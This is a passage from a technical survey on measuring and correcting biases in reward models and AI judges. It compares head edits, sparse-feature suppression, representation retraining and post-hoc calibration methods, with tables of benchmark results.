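With up to four edits, the gains are 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points. These baselines are more convincing than HARVE's, and RRM beat BiasReducer on JudgeBiasBench for two of the five models. But the comparison gives BiasReducer an advantage, because its edits were selected using the benchmark's own responses, though not their labels. On JudgeBiasBench, the edits were selected separately for each of seven types of bias, while the baselines used one fine-tuned model for everything. A developer whose data mix several biases wouldn't have them sorted by type.

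Choosing edits for each dataset didn't always work better than using the same edit throughout. For GRM-3B, BiasReducer's per-dataset selection gained 5.2 points on RM-Bench and 7.4 on Arena-StyleConflict, while always applying the edit that had worked best on the source data gained 7.9 and 13.4.

The largest gain, on Arena-StyleConflict, is also the hardest to interpret. Liu and colleagues built this benchmark from 1,000 human votes in which people chose the shorter response over one at least 1.3 times as long and at least as heavily formatted. A rule that always picks the shorter response would score 100%. The original reward models scored far below chance, so they favored long answers. After the edits, their average was 50.8%, about chance, and three of the five were still below 50%. The edits removed a large part of the bias, but this benchmark can't show whether the models got better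 at recognizing quality.

RM-Bench's hard comparisons have the same limitation, because the wrong answer always has the more elaborate style. For HARVE and BiasReducer, the researchers report only these hard comparisons. HARVE's average gain on them works out to 5.3 points, although the paper's introduction gives 2.4, and almost half of the gain comes from RM-Mistral. The researchers also based their choice of HARVE's strength partly on RM-Bench results, so the test isn't fully independent. Some results within the benchmark got worse. For example, GRM 3B's accuracy fell from 36% to 29% on math, though it rose from 32% to 64% on chat.

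### Suppressing features inside the network

RM-Bench also has "easy" comparisons, in which the right answer has the more elaborate style, and "normal" ones, in which both answers have the same style. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for all three types, so readers can tell a better evaluator from one that has only started to penalize formatting.

SteerRM edits the activations inside the network and leaves the head unchanged. The researchers had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers in Markdown (a simple markup for headings, lists and bold type) and copies with the same words but no markup. They ran both versions through a reward model and through public sparse autoencoders for its base model, which split each layer's 4,096 activations into about 131,000 features. They then selected the top ten features among those that were reliably more active on the Markdown versions.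 Whenever the reward model scores a response, SteerRM sets these ten features to zero and passes the reconstructed activations to the next layer.

Averaged over six reward models, accuracy rose by 7.3 points on hard comparisons and fell by 5.1 on easy ones. On normal comparisons, where style can't help or hurt, it fell by 1.0. The method therefore reduced the influence of formatting but barely changed the models' ability to recognize right answers. Similarly, projecting length out of the 50 AI judges removed the bias but didn't improve their agreement with people.

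The researchers' control experiment shows how misleading hard comparisons can be on their own. They computed the average difference between Markdown and plain activations and subtracted it at each edited layer, with no sparse autoencoder involved. These are the results for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B:

| RM-Bench accuracy | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.9% | 74.9% | 47.3% |
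| Ten features suppressed | 83.9% | 74.1% | 56.5% |
| Average difference subtracted | 20.8% | 54.0% | 81.5% |

The model in the last row has by far the best score on hard comparisons, but its accuracy is near chance when both answers have the same style. It now scores plain text higher almost regardless of content. HARVE and BiasReducer probably didn't do this much damage, since BiasReducer limits the loss on ordinary pairs and HARVE roughly maintained accuracy on its other categories. But they may have gained some of their accuracy on hard comparisons by losing accuracy on easy ones.

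The control does not justify Sun and colleagues' conclusion that sparse features are a prerequisite for removing such biases. It subtracts the same vector from every response, including plain ones that had no formatting to remove, whereas a projection would remove only as much of that vector's direction as each response contains. HARVE also uses plain average differences, and they work at the head without any collapse.

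### What early formatting features mean for edits at the head

Most of the formatting features that Sun and colleagues found are in layers 1 to 3 of the network's 32. One of them responds to almost any double asterisk, the Markdown sign for bold. They searched only the first ten layers because their autoencoders, trained on the base model, don't reconstruct a reward model's activations well in later layers. The search shows that formatting features appear early, as one would expect for visible symbols, but later layers may have formatting features of their own.

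An edit to the head takes effect only after the layers before it have used the information about asterisks. Those layers may have combined the asterisks with other signals into something like "well-organized answer", which mixes style and quality. The head then can't remove the style without losing some of the quality. Formatting could also change how the network processes the content itself. For instance, the network might pick out a claim more readily from a list than from a paragraph. New final weights couldn't undo that, because the paragraph's claim would be weaker or missing in h, the head's input.

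In practice, editing the final weights still seems to remove much of the effect. BiasReducer's gain of 8.3 points on hard comparisons is close to SteerRM's 7.3, although the two methods used different reward models. The closest comparison is between two versions of the Skywork model. HARVE raised a later version from 54.7% to 61.2%, while SteerRM raised the original from 47.3% to 56.5%. HARVE used directions from legal answers that had nothing to do with Markdown.

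Editing early layers can also have unexpected side effects. The researchers took the ten features they had found in the Skywork model and suppressed them in Tulu, another reward model from the same Llama family. Tulu's accuracy on normal comparisons fell from 73.8% to 63.4%. When they suppressed ten features chosen for Tulu itself, accuracy was 73.6%. Some of the Skywork features apparently affected more than how Tulu scored formatting.

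## Biases that a linear correction removes and biases that resist it

The studies of HARVE, BiasReducer and SteerRM used different edits on different biases, so we can't tell from them whether some biases are harder to remove than others. Fein and colleagues tried one kind of edit on several biases in the same five reward models. Three are recent Skywork models, one with 0.6 billion parameters and two with 8 billion. The fourth is a recent 8-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and the fifth is a much weaker 2023 model built on the text encoder DeBERTa.

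To find a cue's direction, the researchers made pairs of responses that differ in that cue and in little else. For hedging, one response gives the answer directly and the other gives the same answer after "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Much as in HARVE, the direction is the rescaled difference between the average h of each kind:

u = (h̄₁ − h̄₀) / |h̄₁ − h̄₀|

Here h̄₁ is the average with the cue and h̄₀ is the average without it, so the method needs no preference labels. The edit projects u out of h. The researchers used a strength of 1 in all but one test, so unlike HARVE's edits, this one doesn't penalize the cue.

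### Length, hedging and position

The length test used GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. A Llama chat model wrote correct and wrong solutions of about 170 to 180 words, then expanded the correct ones to an average of 477 words. The extra words don't make a correct solution less correct, so a reward model should score the expanded version above the wrong solution as often as it does the original.

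| Reward model | Short correct answer, original | Short, edited | Long correct answer, original | Long, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| AllenAI-Llama 8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |

DeBERTa's 83.7% came entirely from a preference for long answers, and without it the model does no better than guessing. The four newer models have the opposite bias, the overcorrection mentioned earlier. The edit raised their accuracy on long correct answers by 2 to 19 points, although the 2-point gain, for Skywork-Llama, wasn't statistically significant. Their accuracy on short correct answers barely changed. This is a clear case of a head gap, because the representation already separated right from wrong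 in the long answers, but the head's length penalty hid the difference.

Editing the same directions also affected scores on RewardBench 2. For DeBERTa, the rank correlation between length and score fell from 0.61 to 0.07. For the newer models, the correlation was 0.27 to 0.47 before the edit and rose slightly after it. A model can therefore penalize a padded math solution and still give longer responses higher scores on average, perhaps because longer responses in RewardBench 2 are often better.

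All five models also penalized hedging. When the correct answer began with an expression of doubt, they preferred it to a direct wrong answer 22.6 points less often on average. After the edit, the average penalty was close to zero, but a preference between direct and hedged versions of a correct answer remained. The table shows how often the models scored the direct version higher, averaged over models and four question sets.

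| | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the model ranks correctly | 92% | 65% |
| Questions the model ranks wrongly | 81% | 40% |

The edited models mostly score direct answers higher when the model can answer the question and hedged answers higher when it can't. The representation apparently encodes something about the model's own uncertainty, and the penalty on all hedging had hidden most of it.

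Full removal can also destroy such information. Fein and colleagues added a label of low, medium or high confidence to correct answers and measured how well the label a model scored highest correlated with its ability to answer the question. Removing the three label directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen 8B but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama. With half-strength removal, Skywork-Llama stayed at 0.35 and the AllenAI model rose from 0.27 to 0.33. In those two models the directions seem to encode real confidence as well as bias, like the overlapping directions in the earlier cosine example.

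Position bias was harder to remove than the researchers' classification suggests. They moved the correct option through positions A to D and measured the standard deviation of accuracy. For DeBERTa, the correction reduced the average over the question sets from 22 points to 6. For the newer models, the average fell only from 7.0 to 6.3, and Skywork-Llama didn't improve. One possible reason is that a model compares the options less accurately when the correct one is in certain positions. In that case, h contains less information about the right answer, and removing the position from h can't restore it.

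The edits did little damage elsewhere. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% at worst, even when the researchers combined the edits. Among the newer models, the largest loss from a single edit was 1.9 points, for the AllenAI model after the length edit. The paper's statistical test is lenient because it checks only whether the loss is below 5 points, roughly the spread among the top five models on the leaderboard.

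### Agreement with the user

To test for sycophancy, the researchers added to each question a sentence in which the user suggests an answer. They kept only questions that the reward model ranked correctly without a suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favored it in 24% (Skywork-Qwen 8B) to 63% (DeBERTa) of cases.

They then computed a direction from responses that did and didn't agree with the suggestion, and projected it out. To check for side effects, they measured how often a correct suggestion helped on questions that the model had ranked wrongly on its own. The figures below weight the four question sets equally, so they differ slightly from the range above.

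| Reward model | Accepts a wrong suggestion, original | Edited | Accepts a right suggestion, original | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 67% | 64% | 44% | 29% |
| Skywork-Qwen 0.6B | 46% | 35% | 47% | 26% |
| Skywork-Qwen 8B | 26% | 18% | 44% | 26% |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | 29% | 24% | 39% | 27% |
| AllenAI-Llama 8B | 52% | 50% | 82% | 28% |
| Mean | 44% | 38% | 51% | 27% |

Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement shares a direction with useful signals. The loss of helpful agreement is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Helpful agreement is measured on questions the model gets wrong on its own, so any edit that made the model ignore the user completely would reduce it to 0%.

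The remaining harmful agreement is better evidence of a complex bias. If a suggestion simply added a fixed bonus to the matching answer, removing the bonus would restore the model's ranking without the suggestion, and harmful agreement would also fall to 0%, but it fell only to 38%. Either the estimated direction missed most of the bonus, or the suggestion also changes how earlier layers process the answers, which an edit to the final weights can't undo.

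A good evaluator would treat a user's suggestion as evidence rather than ignore it, and would give it more weight when unsure of the answer. That requires multiplying agreement by uncertainty, and a linear head can only add them. A refitted head could still do better than projecting out one direction by putting more weight on correctness, which projection never does. The researchers didn't try a refit, so their results show that removing one direction fails but not how far a full refit would get.

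### Why two head edits report less sycophancy

HARVE and BiasReducer both appear to succeed where this correction failed. Liu and colleagues report that HARVE raised the average accuracy of the eight reward models from 77% to 90% on a category of "sycophantic" legal and policy answers. In the BiasReducer study, Liu and colleagues trained two small language models against an edited reward model. An AI judge scored their sycophancy at 0.04 and 0.03, compared with 0.08 and 0.11 for versions trained against the original reward model.

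The three studies define sycophancy differently, though. In HARVE's benchmark, a sycophantic answer sides too much with the user or drops appropriate caveats. One of the category's three types consists entirely of dropped caveats and accounts for more than half of the original models' sycophancy errors. This type resembles the overconfidence that Fein and colleagues removed with a single direction. In the benchmark, the more agreeable or confident answer is also the flawed one by design, so a head can penalize all agreement without losing accuracy.

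BiasReducer treats sycophancy as an attribute of the response, and its sycophancy coordinate may track an eager or flattering tone. The method ranked that coordinate first for one Skywork model on RM-Bench, whose comparisons don't depend on a user's opinion. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, rated the trained models' answers for sycophancy, but the researchers didn't test how those models respond to a false claim by the user, or whether they still accept a true one.

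So the results are compatible. A head edit can make an evaluator reward agreeable or confident wording less. Penalizing agreement only when the user is wrong is harder, and none of these edits has achieved it. A fairer comparison would be to derive HARVE's directions from pairs with wrong suggestions, then test the edited head on correct ones.

Lower scores for one bias can also hide a change in another. Lamparth (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a language model with a penalty on length. Its responses got shorter, but the model became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. Lamparth also proves that a successful correction, an overcorrection and a shift to another bias can all look the same on a fixed test set, even to someone who knows the true reward of every response. The differences appear later, when training produces responses unlike those in the test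 set.

### Preference for particular models' writing

Fein and colleagues also class a preference for the writing style of particular language models as resistant, but they did not try to correct it. They measured how predictable each response is to one language model, per byte of text, and subtracted the median for nine other models. A high value means the text is unusually typical of that model. Across 4,800 responses, these values had an average absolute correlation of about 0.1 with the rewards. The highest correlation was 0.37, between the small Skywork model's rewards and the values for Qwen2.5-7B, or about 14% of the variance in reward ranks.

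These correlations may partly reflect quality, which the researchers didn't hold constant. Responses to which Qwen2.5-7B assigns high probability may be better on average. All five reward models favored such responses, including the DeBERTa model, which came out before Qwen2.5 and so can't have learned the preference from its output.

The one relevant experiment is evidence against the claim that a linear edit can't remove style bias. The argument for that claim is plausible, since style is mixed with content and its effect on the score depends on the prompt. In the experiment, the researchers trained a linear classifier on h to detect each bias, removed the direction it used, and trained another. They scored the classifiers by the probability of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. For length, the scores fell from 0.84–1.00 to 0.51–0.77. For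 style, they fell from 0.66–0.85 to 0.53–0.62, so one direction held most of what a linear classifier could detect about style.

For sycophancy, the classifier instead had to separate agreement with a wrong claim from agreement with a right one. It scored 0.49 to 0.77, and at most 0.61 on four of the five models. This suggests that a new linear head would have difficulty rewarding agreement with right claims while penalizing agreement with wrong ones, although comparing answers to the same question is easier than classifying them one at a time. It doesn't show that agreement itself takes many directions to encode.

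### Values inherited from the base model

Some of a reward model's preferences exist before its head is trained. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten leading reward models built on either Llama or Gemma, two families of open language models. They gave each model questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever, and had it score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. They then looked up the scores for words that psychologists associate with agency, such as "success", or with communion, such as "friends".

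Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. Among their ten top-scoring tokens, Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. The order reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever.

The difference was already present before reward training. The pretrained versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B showed the same pattern in the probabilities they gave the two groups of words. The researchers also treated the gap between two models' log probabilities as a reward, giving very unlikely tokens little weight. For the instruction-tuned versions of these two models, the token that most favored Llama was "Freedom". The token that most favored Gemma was a formatting mark, followed by "Love". "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21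 pairings of Llama and Gemma models of different sizes.

To test whether preference data would erase the difference, Christian and colleagues used LoRA to train reward models on both base models with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training but then stopped narrowing. With a second dataset, it took roughly 100,000 pairs to reduce the gap substantially, and even then a reward model built on Qwen still differed from the other two. An earlier published pair of reward models had a large gap even after more than 630,000 pairs, though their training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its leanings.

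Because the data and settings were identical, the gap must come from the base models. A new head on the same network starts from the same inherited representation, so comparing several heads on that network won't reveal a leaning they all share. A new head might still correct the leaning, though. Few preference pairs require a choice between freedom and love, so ordinary training does little to penalize either preference, and pairs written for the purpose might work much faster. The study didn't test this. A developer would also have to decide which balance is right, because these questions have no correct answer. One-word answers also don't show how much the leaning affects scores for full responses.

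### Retraining the representation

If a cue is too entangled with quality for a head to separate them, training can try to keep it out of h in the first place. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, do this with a method called DIR. (This is a different Li from the one behind *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*.) They fine-tune the whole network together with an extra classifier q, which tries to predict the cue b from the difference Δh between two responses. For length, b records which response is longer. The network's loss is

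L = L_preference + λ · average over i of [log q(b_i | Δh_i) − average over j of log q(b_j | Δh_i)]

The term in brackets is large when Δh predicts the cue of its own pair better than the cues of other pairs in the batch. Training alternates between improving the classifier and changing the network so that the classifier fails. If h held no information about the cue, no head of any kind could use the cue, which is a stronger guarantee than projection gives. In practice, the guarantee depends on how well the classifier, a small two-layer network, can detect information about the cue in h.

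DIR reduced length bias modestly. On RM-Bench, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.533 with ordinary training to 0.468. DIR reduced formatting bias much more. With planted examples that favored bold text and lists, an ordinary reward model preferred the bold version of a response 89% of the time and the list version 92.5% of the time. With DIR, both rates were close to 50%. Accuracy fell by 5 points on one part of RewardBench and rose by 6.5 to 8.7 points on the other three.

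To test sycophancy, Li and colleagues added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to the training data. In one setting it appeared in 40% of the data, and in 70% of those cases it was in the preferred response. They added the phrase to the worse response in each test pair. Ordinary training scored 82.6% and DIR 88.6%. But DIR gained just as much when the phrase was equally common in preferred and rejected responses, with improvements of 4.3 to 6.0 points depending on how much of the data contained it. There the phrase didn't predict the label, so DIR had no misleading correlation to remove, and much of the benefit probably comes from a more general effect of the extra loss term.

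Unlike SteerRM's edit, a version that targeted length and the planted phrase together raised accuracy on RM-Bench's normal comparisons, from 72.8% to 75.1%. Accuracy rose from 39.9% to 46.9% on hard comparisons and fell by only a point on easy ones. That suggests a somewhat better evaluator rather than one that merely penalizes elaborate style.

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, examine when a cue-free representation can be recovered. They assume that hidden variables generate each text and that only some of these variables depend on the cue. If the training data record the cue, and changing it shifts the distribution of the cue-related variables enough, a model that fits the data perfectly recovers the remaining variables, up to an invertible transformation. However, anything statistically dependent on the cue is treated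 as part of the cue in the theorem. If the cue is length and better answers tend to be longer, the recovered variables exclude the part of quality that is related to length. Projection loses information about quality in the same way when the cue and quality directions overlap.

Another theorem covers cues that nobody has recorded. The method uses several annotators, each of whom responds to only some of the variables, and keeps the variables that influence all of them. This works only if no misleading cue influences every annotator. A preference for lists or long answers may be common enough to break that condition, and the method would then treat it as part of quality.

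Ng and colleagues learned the new variables with BERT as the encoder and GPT-2 as the decoder, both small models by current standards, and trained a reward head on the cue-free part. They planted "Yes, you are right." in the training data as a cue to correct answers, then weakened the link between the cue and correctness by varying amounts in the tests. The new head's worst-case accuracy was 63%, compared with 47% for an ordinary head on BERT's features. Guessing would get 50%, so the repaired model was still poor.

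Their ablation used shoe reviews in which color and size were cues to the sentiment. An ordinary head on BERT's features had a worst-case accuracy of 31%. A head on all the new variables, including the cue-related ones, reached 55%, and dropping the cue-related ones raised this to 60%. Most of the accuracy gain therefore came from changing the representation, although dropping the cue-related variables cut the measured bias from 0.42 to 0.15.

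Both studies of planted phrases reduce sycophancy to a fixed opening, and recognizing that opening is far simpler than deciding when a user is wrong. Neither study fitted a new head to the ordinarily trained network using data in which the phrase no longer predicted the label. Refitting the head in this way recovered most of the lost accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA without changing the representation.

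## Calibrating scores after training

Calibration is the least invasive repair because it changes only the evaluator's final score, not the network or the head. It can therefore work on commercial judges whose activations outsiders can't see. An adjustment that uses only the score can correct overconfidence, but correcting a ranking requires other information about the responses.

### Measuring calibration

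A judge is well calibrated if its verdicts are right as often as its confidence implies, for example 80% of the time at a confidence of 0.80. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs. It gives 50 verdicts a confidence of 0.95, and 40 of them (80%) are right. It gives the other 50 a confidence of 0.75, and 30 (60%) are right. The judge is overconfident by 15 percentage points in both groups.

The expected calibration error (ECE), 0.15 here, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size. With real data, researchers first sort the confidences into bins, and the result depends somewhat on the choice of bins. The Brier score needs no bins because it averages the squared difference between each verdict's confidence and its outcome, which is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. At a confidence of 0.95, the squared difference is 0.0025 for a right verdict and 0.9025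 for a wrong one.

A third measure, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), reflects only how well the confidences separate right verdicts from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

| Confidence in the two groups | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
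| 0.95 and 0.75 (original) | 0.15 | 0.223 | 0.62 |
| 0.80 and 0.60 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.62 |
| 0.70 for every verdict | 0 | 0.210 | 0.50 |

The last row has no calibration error, but its confidences don't help identify which verdicts to check. This worsens the Brier score slightly and is clear from the AUROC.

### Adjusting a single score

The standard methods work on the logit of the confidence p, z = log(p/(1 − p)). Temperature scaling fits one number T and replaces p with σ(z/T). With T = 2, confidences of 0.95 and 0.75 become 0.81 and 0.63. Platt scaling fits two numbers and uses σ(az + b). With a = 0.53 and b = −0.18, it gives 0.80 and 0.60, the correct values in this example. Isotonic regression assumes no formula. It fits a step function that never decreases, and it usually needs more labels.

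Grades need a similar adjustment, because AI judges tend to be stricter or more lenient than people and use a different part of the scale. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) matches the distribution of the judge's grades to that of human grades, so that a grade at the judge's 80th percentile becomes the grade at the human 80th percentile.

These calibration methods cannot reverse a reward model's preference between two responses. If the calibration function g is strictly increasing, g(r₁) is greater than g(r₂) exactly when r₁ is greater than r₂, so best-of-N sampling picks the same response as before. Isotonic regression can at most create a tie, because the function it fits has flat parts.

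A judge that compares two responses gives a score p(A), the probability that response A is better, and picks A if p(A) is above 0.5. Platt scaling, unlike temperature scaling, can move a score across that threshold and change the verdict. With a = 1 and b = −0.5, a p(A) of 0.60 becomes 0.48, and the verdict changes from A to B. Ranking the pairs by p(A) still gives the same order. Such a shift can offset a general preference for whichever response comes first, but it applies equally to every pair.

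### Adjustments that also use length or position

An adjustment that takes length into account can reorder responses. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, assume that a reward model's score is the sum of a true reward and a bonus that depends only on length. They estimate the bonus from the scores themselves and correct the gap between two responses as follows:

corrected gap = (r₁ − r₂) − (m(c₁) − m(c₂))

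Here c is a response's length in characters, and m(c) is the average score of responses of about that length. The method estimates m(c) with a smooth curve. Suppose responses of 300 characters average 2.0 points and responses of 900 characters average 3.1. After correction, a 900-character response that led a 300-character one by 0.8 points trails it by 0.3. The method needs no human labels, and correcting 300,000 scores takes 30 seconds on one processor. It measures length directly from the text, so it doesn't depend on finding a length direction in h.

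On RewardBench, the best version raised the average score of 33 reward models by 3.1 points, and the few models that got worse lost about a point at most. The average strength of the rank correlation between length and score fell from 0.29 to 0.02. A cruder method, which subtracts 0.001 points per character from every model's scores, reduced the correlation only to 0.21, partly because the models' scores are on different scales. The fitted curve also reversed fewer pairs than the cruder method in models with little length bias. A version that corrects for headings, lists and bold type gained 1.9 points.

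The correction assumes that long and short responses are equally good on average in the data used to fit the curve. If longer responses are better, m(c) includes some of that quality, and the correction removes it, as projection does when the cue and quality overlap.

Fitting one curve of score against length across many prompts can also strengthen a bias toward long answers. Suppose hard questions get long answers with low scores. The average score then falls with length, even if the model scores longer answers to any given question higher. Subtracting the curve would strengthen that bias. When Fein and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt, projecting out a length direction left less correlation between length and score than Huang and colleagues' correction did.

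Averaging the verdict over both orders can also correct position bias, without fitting any parameters. Suppose the judge's logit for preferring response A is q without position bias, and coming first adds a bonus b. The logit is then q + b when A is first and q − b when A is second. The average of the two probabilities is above 0.5 exactly when q is positive, so averaging gives the same choice the judge would have made without the bonus. This requires a second run per pair. It also can't help if the order changes how well the judge compares the responses, since q then differs between the runs.

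*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) generalizes this kind of correction by modeling the gap between a judge's score and an underlying human preference as a linear function of several measurable features.

### Calibration within groups

*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) treats a bias as miscalibration within a group of pairs. Suppose a judge gives A a probability of 0.60 on pairs in which A is longer, but people prefer A in only 45% of them. Correcting the probability to 0.45 changes these verdicts to B and raises accuracy on them from 45% to 55%. An adjustment based only on the probability would group these pairs with others at 0.60 in which A is shorter, and might change nothing.

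The method, CaLLM, aims for calibration in many groups at once, including groups that nobody has named. It searches for patterns in the judge's errors using the judge's stated confidence and the difference between the two responses' embeddings (vectors that a language model computes from each text). With Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open model from Meta, as both the judge and the source of the embeddings, accuracy rose by an average of 4.6 points across five datasets. Calibration error typically fell by 64% for groups based on position, 60% for length and 46% for whether a response came from the judge's own model family. Adding which response was longer as an input reduced the length error by about another third. The paper also proves that a bias can remain if the embeddings reveal neither the group nor the pattern of errors.

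This is close to training a new head that takes the old score as one of its inputs. On the largest dataset, the method had about 59,000 labeled pairs, so some of the gain may come from learning what the annotators liked rather than from removing a bias. The accuracy comparison doesn't separate the two, since baselines such as order-averaging used no human labels.

### Regression on the judge's explanation

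Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative LLM Judges*, also combine the old score with a representation. The judge writes an explanation e and a grade s as usual. The researchers take an embedding φ(e) of the explanation from the judge's last layer and fit a linear regression to human grades:

predicted grade = θ·φ(e) + βs + c

The table shows results for two judges, Prometheus 7B and Llama-3.1-8B, grading summaries from 1 to 7 and the helpfulness of chat responses on a five-point scale. The regressions used about 860 and 2,030 human grades.

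| Task and judge | Squared error, original | Squared error, fitted | Rank correlation, original | Rank correlation, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Prometheus | 6.35 | 2.63 | 0.315 | 0.292 |
| Summaries, Llama | 4.70 | 2.70 | 0.212 | 0.176 |
| Helpfulness, Prometheus | 2.23 | 1.43 | 0.152 | 0.244 |
| Helpfulness, Llama | 2.19 | 1.37 | 0.186 | 0.243 |

On summaries, the error fell by more than 40% while the ranking got slightly worse. Most of the drop in error comes from putting the grades on the right scale. The reported correlations imply that assigning every summary the average human grade would produce an error of about 2.9, far below either judge's and only slightly above the fitted models'. On helpfulness, the ranking improved, so the explanation's embedding added information missing from the grade.

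Sahoo and colleagues predicted preferences by fitting a logistic regression to the difference between the embeddings of two explanations, one per response. On OffsetBias, a set of pairs in which the worse response contains a planted flaw, this method used about 680 labels to raise Llama's accuracy from 61.5% to 80.0%, matching a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge that grades each response separately. Fine-tuning reached 72.3%. On Nectar, where GPT-4 supplied the rankings, the same method lowered Llama's accuracy from 64.2% to 63.5%, while fine-tuning reached 77.0%.

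In principle the regression can't do worse than the judge, because setting θ to zero and β to 1 reproduces the original grade. But the fit penalizes large weights, including β, which pulls it away from that solution. The published version, *Quantitative LLM Judges Using Post-Hoc Score Calibration* (Sahoo, Karnuthala et al., 2026), claims consistent improvement only on the measures that each regression was trained on.

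### Predicting which verdicts are wrong

A head can also estimate whether the judge's verdict is right, without changing it. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to do this from activations at the last token, using the Brier score as the loss. The judges first reason in writing, then state a confidence. The training data came from PPE, which has about 23,000 pairs, partly human preferences and partly questions with known answers. In each cell below, the first figure is for the judge's stated confidence and the second is for the probe.

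| Judge | ECE, PPE known answers | ECE, JudgeBench | ECE, RewardBench | AUROC, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.174, 0.075 | 0.188, 0.119 | 0.038, 0.145 | 0.47, 0.52 |
| Llama 70B | 0.131, 0.025 | 0.145, 0.077 | 0.045, 0.067 | 0.58, 0.58 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.108, 0.028 | 0.107, 0.059 | 0.027, 0.106 | 0.69, 0.71 |

On hard questions, the probes were much better calibrated than the judges' stated confidence but hardly better at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. Across seven judges on JudgeBench, the probes' AUROC ranged from 0.52 to 0.71, on average only about 0.01 above that of the stated confidence. Most of the calibration gain therefore comes from lowering the confidences to a realistic level. Platt scaling fitted to the stated confidence and the same labels might have achieved much of this gain.

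On RewardBench, where the judges are usually right, the probes were too cautious and less well calibrated than the judges' stated confidence. A confidence score fitted to hard questions can be wrong for easy ones even if it still ranks the verdicts correctly.

Shaik and colleagues trained probes for a narrower target, predicting flipped verdicts. They fitted the probes on 534 JudgeBench pairs, then applied them unchanged to 1,802 MT-Bench pairs. The last column is the Brier score of a forecast that gives every MT-Bench pair the true average flip rate.

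| Judge | AUROC, JudgeBench | AUROC, MT-Bench | Brier score, MT-Bench | Constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.234 | 0.235 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.135 | 0.142 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.110 | 0.143 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.150 | 0.155 |

The ranking by risk transferred well, much better than the preference probes in the 50-judge study did. But the probabilities were clearly better than the constant forecast only for Qwen3-8B, so a developer would probably need to recalibrate them on the new data.

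These estimates let a system abstain or pass a doubtful verdict to a person. Suppose a human check costs $1 and a wrong verdict costs $3. A check is then worthwhile when the chance of an error is above one third, or equivalently when confidence is below 0.67. In the 100-pair example, the original confidences of 0.95 and 0.75 would trigger no checks, while the calibrated ones would send the 50 less certain pairs to a person. If the person is always right, the final accuracy is 90%, compared with 85% if the 50 pairs were chosen at random. Calibration makes the threshold correspond to the actual chance of an error, and a high AUROC means the checks catch more errors.

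A flip predictor could also reduce the number of judgments needed for order-averaging by choosing which pairs to judge twice, though Shaik and colleagues didn't test such a policy. Even a perfect flip predictor would miss many wrong verdicts that are stable. On JudgeBench, the original verdicts were right 47% to 51% of the time on pairs that flipped and only 60% to 69% on pairs that didn't.

### Correcting an average

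Some uses of an evaluator require only an average, such as the share of a model's answers that are correct or its win rate on a leaderboard. A small human-labeled sample can correct this average, but the evaluator's individual verdicts stay the same.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, consider a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and also 30% of incorrect ones. If a model's true accuracy is θ, the judge accepts a share p = 0.3 + 0.6θ of its answers. A model with 50% accuracy appears to have 60%, and one with 70% appears to have 72%, so the judge makes a 20-point improvement look like 12 points. Solving for θ gives the correction, where q₁ is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts and q₀ the share of incorrect answers that it rejects:

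θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

People label a sample to estimate q₀ and q₁. The corrected average for the first model is then 50%, but a quarter of the answers that the judge accepted are still wrong, and the formula doesn't identify which ones. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) uses a judge to help estimate a GPT-4 model's win rate, and that judge agreed with people on only 68% of individual comparisons. Correcting an average doesn't fix errors in individual scores, so it doesn't help best-of-N sampling or reinforcement learning, which depend on those scores.

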